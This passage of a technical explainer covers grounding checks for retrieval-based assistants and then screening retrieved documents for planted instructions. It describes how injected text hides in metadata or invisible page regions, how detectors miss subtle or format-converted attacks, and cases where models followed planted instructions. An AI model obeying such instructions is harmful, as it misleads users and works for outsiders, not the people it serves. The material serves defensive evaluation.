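Google puts the delay at under 500 milliseconds, which it considers short enough for a chatbot to check every answer.

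### Microsoft: explanations and corrections

Microsoft's groundedness detection has a fast mode, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, and an explaining mode, which also gives reasons for flagging each unsupported segment. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live applications and the explaining mode for development and debugging. Explanations take longer, and in the 2024 version Microsoft required customers to supply their own GPT-4o model to write them.

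Customers also choose a domain (Medical or Generic) and a task (summarisation or question answering). These settings adjust how sensitive the check is and how it makes corrections. The travel assistant would use Generic and question answering.

Microsoft's correction feature is optional and still in preview. In the travel answer, it should change "your manager" to "a director". When the feature launched, Microsoft stressed that it makes output more reliable but does not guarantee perfect results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

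Microsoft optimised its grounding check for English. The service accepts text in other languages, so a company could run it on German answers and get verdicts that look normal but are less reliable.

### How much text each service accepts

The table compares the three services. Microsoft's limits come from its *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which also lists a cap of 50 grounding checks a second for standard customers.

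| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 100,000 characters | 200 facts of up to 10,000 characters each | 55,000 characters |
| Question | Up to 1,000 characters | Not used | 3 words to 7,500 characters |
| Answer | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops | 7,500 characters |
| Result | Grounding and relevance scores | Support score and citations; sentence scores on request | Verdict; explanation and correction on request |

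Ten passages of 800 tokens total roughly 32,000 characters, which fits within all three limits. Fifty, the most that OpenAI's retrieval service returns, total about 160,000, too many for a single call to Amazon or Microsoft. The application would have to leave some out, and a claim that depended on a missing passage would look unsupported. Microsoft's three-word minimum also excludes very short questions, such as "Hotel limit?"

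### What can follow a failed check

The simplest response to a failed check is to block the answer. Amazon's service replaces it with a message the customer wrote in advance. The service can also report the result without acting on it, so customers can see how often the check would block answers before they turn blocking on.

Another option is to show the answer with a warning. Contextual AI's *Groundedness scoring of model responses now Generally Available* describes a service that scores individual passages of text and visually marks the unsupported ones. Developers can use the scores to add caveats or hide claims. A warning preserves the useful parts of an answer, but the reader has to work out whether the flagged claims are true, which is difficult for an employee who asked because they didn't know the policy.

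The application can also try again after a failed check. Gloo, a company that provides retrieval services to developers, points out that a check can fail because the search was too narrow. It recommends widening the search, generating a new answer once and, if that also fails, telling the user plainly that the documents don't confirm an answer. Gloo advises against further attempts because they keep the user waiting and because, it says, a model that can't support a claim from five sources rarely can from ten. It gives no data for the second reason.

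Retrying should help the travel assistant if the search missed the passage about directors. If the model misread that passage, a wider search won't help, although a second attempt may still produce a better answer.

If the employee asks a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", a search on those words may find nothing, and the grounding check will then reject a correct answer for lack of sources. Gloo's remedy is to save the passages retrieved for the original question and check the answer against them again.

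Blocking, correcting and regenerating all work best if the user hasn't yet seen the faulty answer. Gloo therefore recommends holding back anything a user might repeat or act on until the check is complete, even though this delays the answer.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

Microsoft's examples of correction each involve one wrong name, date or number. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests repairs on longer answers from RAGTruth, the collection in which people marked unsupported words. A fine-tuned model flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. According to the human labels, 740 of these contained errors and 176 were clean. The model missed another 203 faulty answers, so they never reached the repair stage.

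Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each one, and the 3,014 claims below 0.5 went to repair. The researchers compared three methods:

- Deletion removed the claim.
- Substitution replaced it with the source text that shared the most words with it, or deleted it if no replacement was acceptable.
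- Rewriting had a smaller model reword the claim, then fell back on substitution and finally on deletion.

A safeguard called the "do-no-harm gate" checked each rewrite before accepting it. It looked for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source, then tested again whether the source supported the edited text. The smaller model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed.

In one case, a woman could receive a 15-year prison sentence according to the source, and the answer added an unsupported arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while substitution and rewriting removed only the date and kept the 15-year term. But in a restaurant description, substitution replaced a claim about the ambience with a complaint about the menu. The complaint came from the source, and the gate doesn't test whether a replacement is on the same topic as the original claim.

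Three language models then judged whether each complete answer contained unsupported content. For each model, the table shows the percentage-point drop in the share of answers judged to contain such content.

| Repair | Claims left, including edited ones | Fall, Qwen | Fall, Llama | Fall, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Substitution | 72% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
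| Rewriting | 79% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods helped according to every judge, and deletion helped most, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. Of the answers that people had labelled clean, Qwen classified only 25.6% as clean before any repair, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Qwen's scores showed the largest improvements, but Qwen was also used to select the claims to repair, so its scores partly reflect agreement with its own selections.

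Deletion also has a built-in advantage on this measure because an empty answer contains nothing unsupported. Deleting the incorrect sentence from the travel answer would leave "The limit is $210", which is true and grounded, but the employee would not learn that a more expensive room needs approval. Replacing the incorrect sentence with the policy's own sentence about directors would be better. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, and they recommend none of the three methods over the others.

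The repairs also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the human labels marked as error-free, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each answer it edited. This happened because the model that checked the claims flagged many that had no marked errors. It caught 86% of the claims that contained marked errors, but only 40% of the claims it flagged contained one. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 would have raised the 40% to 46% but reduced the 86% to 79%.

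The 83.5% figure overstates the damage because it covers only clean answers that the first model had wrongly flagged. The repairs changed about 147 of the 1,757 clean answers in the full set, or 8%. Some of those edits may have been right, since Yu and colleagues found many errors that the original RAGTruth annotators had missed.

The cut-off also sent about half of the claims in question-answering responses to repair, compared with a third of those in summaries. A company that uses one cut-off for both tasks could have far more editing in its chatbot than in its summariser.

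The researchers also tested whether a larger detector would flag answers more accurately. They trained versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters five times each. One run at each size produced no usable output. In the remaining runs, the larger version averaged an F1 of 0.79 and the smaller 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The repair experiment used the larger version's best run, so a typical run would probably have selected answers less accurately.

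### Whether the platform or the application should check

Gloo assigns retrieval to the platform and verification to the application, because the application decides what text reaches the user. Its own service returns a fluent answer even when the search finds nothing, and only a flag shows that no source contributed. In Gloo's test on a collection of five documents, displayed answers with no sources were about four times as common as answers with an unverified quotation or title. Gloo warns against generalising from such a small sample. The application can detect answers with no sources simply by reading the flag.

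In Gloo's guide, the application checks that flag first, then looks for each quotation and title in the retrieved text. This is much narrower than an entailment check. "Your manager must approve" is neither a quotation nor a title, so the travel assistant's error would pass. The check can also flag a correct answer, such as one saying that a series has no episode with a certain name, because the name doesn't appear in the sources. One advantage of Gloo's exact matching is that it searches each source separately, which exposes a quotation assembled from two documents. A check that combines its sources, as Amazon's does, might miss it.

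Other companies put the check in shared services. Google's search product can filter the answers it generates, using a low or high threshold, but the filter is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *GroundingSpec*. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* (2026) adds Amazon's checks to a gateway that passes messages between applications and models.

Microsoft also builds groundedness detection into its model service. This version works only with streamed answers and in four regions, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the user's request goes through unfiltered, and the application can tell only by checking for an error notice.

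Microsoft also does not yet support the groundedness control for agents, and an agent's guardrail fully overrides that of its underlying model. If the company rebuilt the travel assistant as an agent that can book rooms, the control could remain in the guardrail's settings but would no longer take effect, even though wrong answers would cost more.

Part of this disagreement disappears if the platform scores the answers and the application decides what to do with the scores. The platform can score every application's answers in the same way, but the application is better placed to choose a response because it has the earlier conversation and controls what the user sees. Google's check grounding API already works this way. Even with a platform check switched on, someone has to confirm that each application waits for the result and responds sensibly if none arrives.

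## How accurate grounding checks are

A grounding check is worth running only if unsupported answers are common enough to matter and the check finds them without rejecting too many good ones. Researchers have measured how common unsupported answers are and how accurately checks detect them, mostly on older models. The results vary widely with the task and with who decides what counts as an error.

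### How often answers are unsupported

In 2024, legal publishers were advertising RAG as a cure for hallucination (statements that a model invents). LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick them to suit the results. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was this low partly because the tool gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

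Those figures describe products from 2024, and they don't measure how often answers were ungrounded. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. They judged answers by the law in force, so one that faithfully repeated an overruled case failed their test but could pass a grounding check. Sardana (2025) went further in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* and counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

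*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the narrow meaning, because its annotators compared each answer only with the text that the model had received. They found unsupported content in 43% of answers from six models released in 2023. On question answering, GPT-4 had errors in 5% of its answers and the smallest Llama 2 model in 52%. Across all six models, 29% of answers to questions contained errors, compared with 69% of restaurant descriptions written from structured business data.

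Few hallucination rates are available for 2026 models. Vectara, which sells a grounding check, runs a leaderboard that uses its own detector to score models' summaries of a private set of articles. In March 2026, the detector flagged 10.4% of summaries from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). The true rates could be higher, since the detector missed between 39% and 73% of the faulty answers in tests by Yu and colleagues, or lower, if some of the flags were false alarms. The rates also may not apply to the travel assistant, because its job isn't to summarise articles.

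In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8%. This is an average over four tests, only one of which concerns answers based on supplied documents, so it doesn't mean that 31% of such answers were unsupported.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in the supplied documents. Given 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions the documents answered, but invented information for 30.4% of the questions about non-existent things. Most models invented more as the text grew longer. An employee who asks about a housing allowance that the company has never offered is therefore at more risk of getting a false answer than one who asks about the hotel limit.

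### How researchers test a check

Researchers test a grounding check by running it on answers already labelled as supported or unsupported. Language models are cheaper labellers than people, and *CORTEX* (2026) describes a dataset, HalluRAG, whose labels all come from GPT-4o. But a checker built on a language model tends to make the same mistakes as a language model that labels the answers, so the test can miss those mistakes.

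Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how much this inflates scores. They had a language model label a set of answers, then tested a judge based on similar prompting. The judge scored an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels, but only 0.69 against people's labels for the same answers. One compromise is to show an automated judge examples of errors that people have marked in other answers about the same source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this method agrees with people notably better than earlier automated methods do.

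Labels can apply to a whole answer, a sentence or a span of words. For example, the travel assistant replied, "The limit is $210. Above that your manager must approve." At the answer level, a check succeeds if it flags this reply for any reason, even if it objects to the correct figure of $210. At the sentence level it must flag the second sentence, and at the span level it should mark only "your manager". Scores drop as the labelled unit gets smaller. In Niu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 fell from 0.63 on whole answers to 0.28 on spans.

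For whole answers, the formulas for precision, recall and F1 are:

precision = faulty answers flagged / all answers flagged

recall = faulty answers flagged / all faulty answers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but an F1 score means little unless the reader knows what a check that flags every answer would score on the same test set. Such a check has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of faulty answers in the set. If half the answers are faulty, its F1 is 0.67.

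### RAGTruth

RAGTruth is the standard test for grounding checks. It contains news summaries, restaurant descriptions, and answers to everyday questions based on three retrieved passages. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third stepped in when they differed considerably. The first two agreed 92% of the time on whether a response contained unsupported words, and 79% of the time on which words were unsupported.

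In a typical case, a passage on pregnancy scans recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and says that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase as a conflict. They also marked details that were probably true but absent from the source, such as a restaurant taking credit cards.

Of the 2,700 answers in the test portion, 943 contain marked errors. The table gives published F1 scores for whole answers, which Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) collected in *Beyond Document Grounding*. The first row is calculated from the share of faulty answers. RAG-HAT is an 8-billion-parameter model.

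| Check | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | n/a | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 2024 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 2024 | 0.79 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 2025 | 0.79 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 2026 | 0.82 |
| RAG-HAT | 2024 | 0.84 |

The scores come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, it is striking that the highest score is two years old. The restaurant descriptions also raise the overall scores. The fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 0.88 on those but 0.68 on question answering and 0.59 on news summaries. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 on the descriptions. It caught every faulty one, but only 64% of those it flagged contained errors. About two thirds of the descriptions contain errors, so flagging all of them would have scored about as well.

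Faulty labels may explain part of the standstill. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators rechecked 408 of the answers, the number of spans marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a check would have lost points for finding an unmarked error, and a check trained on those labels would have learned to ignore such errors. On the new labels, an earlier LettuceDetect model found only 23% of the faulty answers, although 92% of its flags were correct.

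The best published result on the relabelled set is an F1 of 0.89, from Yu and colleagues' own RT4CHART with the open-weight model GLM-4.7 as its judge. It caught 98% of the faulty answers with 81% precision. This F1 isn't comparable with the 0.84 because the new labels average two errors per answer. Most of the 408 answers are therefore probably faulty, and a check that flags most answers does well on such a set.

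### Longer documents and natural errors

RAGTruth's passages are short. For question answering, the source text averages about 1,300 characters, while ten passages at OpenAI's default size would total roughly 32,000. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly to provide longer source texts. It has 3,224 answers, with source texts that average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. Up to six people labelled each sentence, because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time in training, while two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

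None of the six checks that the researchers tried reached an F1 of 0.7. The best, at 0.69, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, slightly ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task. About 35% of the answers contain errors, so flagging everything would score 0.52. (The researchers had selected questions likely to produce errors, so the 35% says nothing about ordinary use.)

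When the source exceeded 5,000 characters, the prompted Claude model's score fell from 0.72 to 0.62, and the fine-tuned model's from 0.70 to 0.50. Two default passages would put the travel assistant over that length. All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably handle long text better, but nobody has published TRIVIA+ scores for them in this comparison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether artificial errors are a fair substitute for natural ones. To reduce labelling work, many benchmarks use wrong answers that a model was told to write. The fine-tuned check reached an F1 of 0.996 on one such benchmark, HaluEval, but the same method reached only 0.67 and 0.66 on natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. A vendor that reports near-perfect detection may have tested on artificial errors.

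### A check that needs no training

Most of the stronger small checks learned from labelled examples, which are expensive to collect. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a way around this. An ordinary language model, which need not be the one that wrote the answer, computes how probable each sentence is with the retrieved text in the prompt and again without it. For a sentence *s*, the score is

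gap(*s*) = average over the tokens *t* of *s* of [log *P*(*t* | sources) − log *P*(*t* | no sources)]

where both probabilities also take account of the question and the preceding words. Few models would guess a hotel limit of $210 without the policy, so "The limit is $210" should have a large gap. Approval by a manager is an easy guess with or without the policy, so the second sentence should have a small gap, and the check flags it.

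Bouke compared this method with five established ones on identical inputs: 600 RAGTruth answers (half of them faulty), 884 meeting summaries and 598 short answers from RAGBench. No method was tested on source documents that had been used to tune it. Each method was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

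| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and needed only 1.7 times as much computation as this version. Adding the gap method's measurements to MiniCheck or to the judge improved neither. A platform that can run MiniCheck has little reason to choose the gap method, except perhaps in a language or field where no trained check exists, though Bouke tested only English.

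MiniCheck did better when it read all the sources together (0.831) than when it read them piece by piece (0.792), which supports giving a checker the passages as one text. On RAGTruth, scoring an answer by its most suspicious sentence instead of the average across its sentences raised the gap method's AUC for finding faulty answers from 0.736 to 0.814. This is contrary to the older result from Laban and colleagues.

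### Accuracy on unfamiliar material

Every method in Bouke's comparison did worse on RAGBench than on RAGTruth. MiniCheck fell from 0.831 to 0.647, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. Bouke suggests that a model can often answer short factual questions from memory, so the sources make little difference to its probabilities. That would explain the gap method's fall but not MiniCheck's. All the methods may have done worse because the experiment cut sources off at 1,800 tokens, which removed text from about a quarter of the RAGBench cases. A correct sentence looks unsupported if its evidence was cut.

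Kovács and colleagues provide a cleaner test of unfamiliar material. They built 74,285 examples from software code, the output of developers' tools, research papers, software manuals and Wikipedia pages. Each began as a correct answer. For half, a language model proposed one or two small changes, such as replacing a real function name with a plausible invented one. Software then applied the changes and recorded which characters were wrong. The researchers reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test portion and kept 2,015.

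LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth's ordinary prose, had a span-level F1 of 0.17 on the code. Its F1 for whole answers fell from 0.79 on RAGTruth to 0.68 on the code. Flagging every code answer would have scored 0.67, so the model had lost nearly all its ability to tell good answers from bad. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did flag every answer, which gave it a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

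Large general-purpose models also performed poorly. Nemotron-3-Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, was the best of the untrained judges on code, with a span-level F1 of 0.22. It often marked correct new code as unsupported because the code was not already in the files, even though a programmer who asks for a fix wants new code.

The researchers recovered much of the loss by fine-tuning LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on examples from all the sources. The table compares its span-level F1 with that of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that received only a general prompt.

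| Material | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Software manuals | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Most of these errors are artificial, and the small model was trained on errors made in the same way, so its scores probably overstate its accuracy. On RAGTruth, where people marked errors that models had made without being asked to, its span-level F1 was 0.57. Still, the comparison suggests that a check that works on policy documents may not work on spreadsheets or code.

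### Why most alarms can be false

Test sets contain many faulty answers because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. A working assistant should produce far fewer, so a larger share of the check's alarms would be false.

Suppose a company's assistants give 10,000 answers and 5% are ungrounded, which is about GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth's questions. Suppose also that a grounding check catches 80% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of the grounded ones. It would catch 400 of the 500 ungrounded answers, miss the other 100, and wrongly flag 950 of the 9,500 grounded answers. Only 400 of its 1,350 flags, about 30%, would be correct.

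In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are bad, *r* the share of bad answers caught and *f* the share of good answers flagged, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On a test set in which 35% of the answers were faulty, as in RAGTruth, this imaginary check would have a precision of 81% and an F1 of 0.81, close to the best published scores. If only 5% were faulty, its F1 would fall to 0.43. For half of its alarms to be right at that rate, it would have to flag only about 4% of good answers instead of 10%.

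Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The rates in the first two columns below are invented but typical of grounding checks.

| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 60% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 51% |
| As above | 80% | 10% | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| Stricter | 90% | 20% | 50 | 1,900 | 19% |

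The stricter setting catches 50 more bad answers but also flags 950 more good ones, or 19 good answers flagged for each extra bad one caught. That may be acceptable if a wrong answer could harm a patient. It probably isn't for questions about hotel limits, because employees would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

The check is still useful at the middle setting. Of the 8,650 answers it passes, 1.2% are bad, compared with 5% before the check. Whether 950 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Bouke recommends using this kind of detector to decide what a person should review first, and advises against letting it block answers by itself.

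False alarms do less harm if the system has another answer to offer. For each of 450 RAGTruth prompts, Niu and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and used their fine-tuned detector to choose the one with fewer suspected errors. The share of faulty answers fell from 9.8% with random choice to 5.6%. For two weaker models, the same rule lowered the share from 52% to 41%. Accepting only answers with no suspected errors lowered it to 19% for the weaker pair, but left 122 of the 450 prompts without an answer.

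### Tests of the commercial services

A search found no independent accuracy test of the grounding checks from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so buyers can compare their prices, limits and features but not how many errors they catch. Studies that mention commercial tools are often referring to other software. *InterpDetect* (2025), for example, uses the term for RAGAS, TruLens and RefChecker, toolkits that developers run with a language model of their choice. It also set the thresholds for RAGAS and TruLens at the values that gave the highest F1, which a customer without labelled answers can't do.

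Yu and colleagues' trial of Vectara's detector is the closest thing to an outside test of a commercial service. The detector found only 27% of the faulty answers in the set of 408. On their larger set of 2,675 answers, it found 61% of the faulty ones, and 89% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Two of RT4CHART's developers had relabelled the larger set after a language model selected the cases for review. This process may have favoured detectors that rely on language models, including RT4CHART.

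A company can test a service on its own answers, but this is laborious because few of them are ungrounded. If 5% are ungrounded, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 50 ungrounded ones. A check that caught 40 of those would have a measured recall of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Someone would have to compare all 1,000 answers with their sources, and TRIVIA+ suggests that one reader per answer isn't enough when the sources are long.

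### Errors outside the reach of any grounding check

Even a perfect grounding check passes answers that repeat an outdated or false source. In a trial run before their main study, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a later case that described *Casey*'s rule and that no court had overturned. A grounding check against that case could well pass the answer. Defences against false sources have to act on the documents, or on how the model combines them.

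Removing a link to a bad source can make an error harder to notice if the false statement stays in the text. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing any case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any to overruled cases. Without a citation, readers lost the easiest way to discover that the rule was out of date.

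Grounding checks also miss omissions. The researchers received an answer from Lexis+ AI that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour. The answer cited a court case that did discuss the law, but left out that the court had struck the law down in that case. A travel answer shortened to "The limit is $210" would also get a perfect score.

To detect an omission, a check would instead have to take each important fact in the sources and look for it in the answer. Someone would first have to decide which facts matter to this employee's question. If the search never fetched the passage about directors, the check still couldn't detect that the answer had left it out.

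## Screening retrieved passages for instructions

A grounding check runs after the model has written its answer, so it can't stop a planted instruction from influencing that answer. It may not flag the answer either. If a partner hotel's brochure says that no price limit applies there, the brochure would support an answer that repeats this. Screening is meant to remove the instruction before the model receives the brochure.

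### From upload to prompt

The company can first stop the brochure when someone asks to add it to the index. Accepting only documents written by its own staff would keep out most planted instructions, but it would also exclude every brochure. An approved source can still contain text written by outsiders. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, lists calendar entries, product reviews and table cells as places where outsiders can write text that an assistant later retrieves.

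If the company accepts the brochure, software converts it to plain text, which can include words that no human reader would see. Microsoft (2025) gives the examples of white text on a white background and characters that don't print. On the web, most planted instructions seem to be hidden. A survey of 1.2 billion web addresses, cited in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions, roughly 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

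Removing hidden text takes little computation and doesn't require the software to judge what the text means. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports a test of a résumé-screening system on 104 documents, 72 of which contained planted instructions. All 72 attacks worked on the undefended system. Stripping markup cut the attack success rate to 33%, and adding two more filters, including one that deletes instructions, cut it to 17%. The attacks may have been easy to stop, since marking the résumé as untrusted inside the prompt stopped them all without any filtering.

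Stripping hidden text can remove useful information. A policy's metadata may contain the date it takes effect, and a picture's hidden description may be the only record of what it shows. Stripping also leaves visible instructions in place, and finding those requires a detector.

A detector can scan a document when it enters the index or when a search returns it. Scanning at indexing time happens once per document, with no user waiting, so the company can use a slow detector and have a person review what it flags. The detector can also scan the whole document before software splits it into passages, in case an instruction runs across two of them. But nobody has asked a question yet, so the detector can't check whether the text fits the question. The company also has to rescan the index when a better detector comes out.

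Scanning at retrieval time lets the detector compare each passage with the question. It is also the only option for text that never enters the index, such as live web search results. However, it delays every answer.

### What detectors learn

The simplest detector checks passages against a list of suspicious phrases and patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports results on three public collections with more than 8,000 attacks in total, and states that this approach detects at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

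Most current detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect texts with and without planted instructions, label them, and train a small language model to estimate the probability that a text contains an attack. The platform then blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Many of these models accept only 512 tokens at a time, so software must either score a longer passage in pieces or cut it off. If it cuts off an 800-token passage at the limit, the detector never receives the last third.

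Microsoft describes its detector, Prompt Shields, as a fine-tuned model that works in real time. One part screens what users type, and another screens documents for planted commands, such as attempts to commit fraud, extract information or change the assistant's rules. Customers can run the document scan on user input and on the output of the assistant's tools. They can block flagged text or only record the flag.

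The standalone version accepts up to five documents per call, with 10,000 characters in total, according to Microsoft. Ten passages of 800 tokens would need four calls. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the models were trained and tested on eight languages and may work less well in others. The service can also miss attacks and flag legitimate text, but the document gives no rate for either. Liu's comparison of detectors doesn't provide these rates because it leaves out closed commercial services.

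### nokast-secureRAG

Most classifiers score a passage without the user's question, which can make ordinary instructions look like attacks. An instruction to delete old files is normal in a software manual but suspicious in a hotel brochure. nokast-secureRAG, the detector presented in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, takes the question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and then labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

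The detector has about 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on data produced by larger models. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote 5,233 questions with matching retrieved text, some of it containing attacks. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family labelled each case without access to the first model's label. The two labels matched in 95% of cases, and the detector was trained on 3,835 of those.

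The main test used 659 other cases on which the two models agreed. A separate test used 120 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same sentence, which belonged in one but was an attack in the other. A detector got credit for a pair only if it labelled both texts correctly.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean cases flagged | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
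| Same small model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's general safety filter) | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M (Meta) | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

The comparison gives nokast-secureRAG an advantage because the same model wrote both its training and test cases, and some attack templates appear in both. The other detectors were trained on different material. Keeping only the cases on which two large models agreed also removed many of the hard ones. This filter removed one or both sentences from about half the sentence pairs, so the pair test had to use the original labels.

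The detector also relies less on the question than its design suggests. With the question blanked out, it still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of clean cases. Most of the evidence is evidently in the retrieved text, and the question helps mainly with ambiguous sentences.

A detector that barely needs the question could also scan documents at indexing time. A single check takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, mostly to write the explanation, and a user waiting for an answer would notice that delay. In batches, the average falls to 37 milliseconds per passage, so scanning an index of 50,000 passages would take about half an hour.

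The detector recognises instructions, not falsehoods. It flagged only 2 of 300 passages that contained false statements and no instructions.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers, with and without planted instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate an assistant that searches calendars, bank records or shop databases, and the detector screens the results. For each benchmark, Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of clean texts, then measured the share of attacks it caught. The table shows five of the fifteen detectors.

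| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but missed 98% of the AgentDojo attacks. The difference is probably because PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among those texts, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document.

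Another result suggests that the form of the training text matters more than which attacks it contains. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu placed in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside database records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both simulations, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and its published training sources contained none of the test attacks.

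The travel assistant's policies and brochures are probably closer to BIPIA's emails and tables than to bank records. This is a concern because only PIGuard caught more than 57% of the BIPIA attacks at this threshold. All these rates are upper limits, since an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97% across three detectors and several kinds of attack. The detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 0.99 of being safe, so having a person review borderline scores would have caught almost none of them. Biswas attributes these errors to the detectors' reliance on harmful wording. An instruction to leave out a price limit contains no alarming words, so it could easily pass.

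File conversion can also hide an attack from a detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on web pages, reports that the share of attacks caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when software converted the pages to Markdown, a simplified text format, even though the planted instructions remained intact. Many RAG systems convert pages this way before indexing them, so a company should test a detector on the converted text.

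Even so, a separate scan can catch instructions that the answering model would obey. In 74% of the cases in *BrowseSafe++* where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that instruction in a separate detection test.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly drops 1% of clean passages, and each request retrieves ten. If the errors are independent, the share of clean requests that lose at least one passage is

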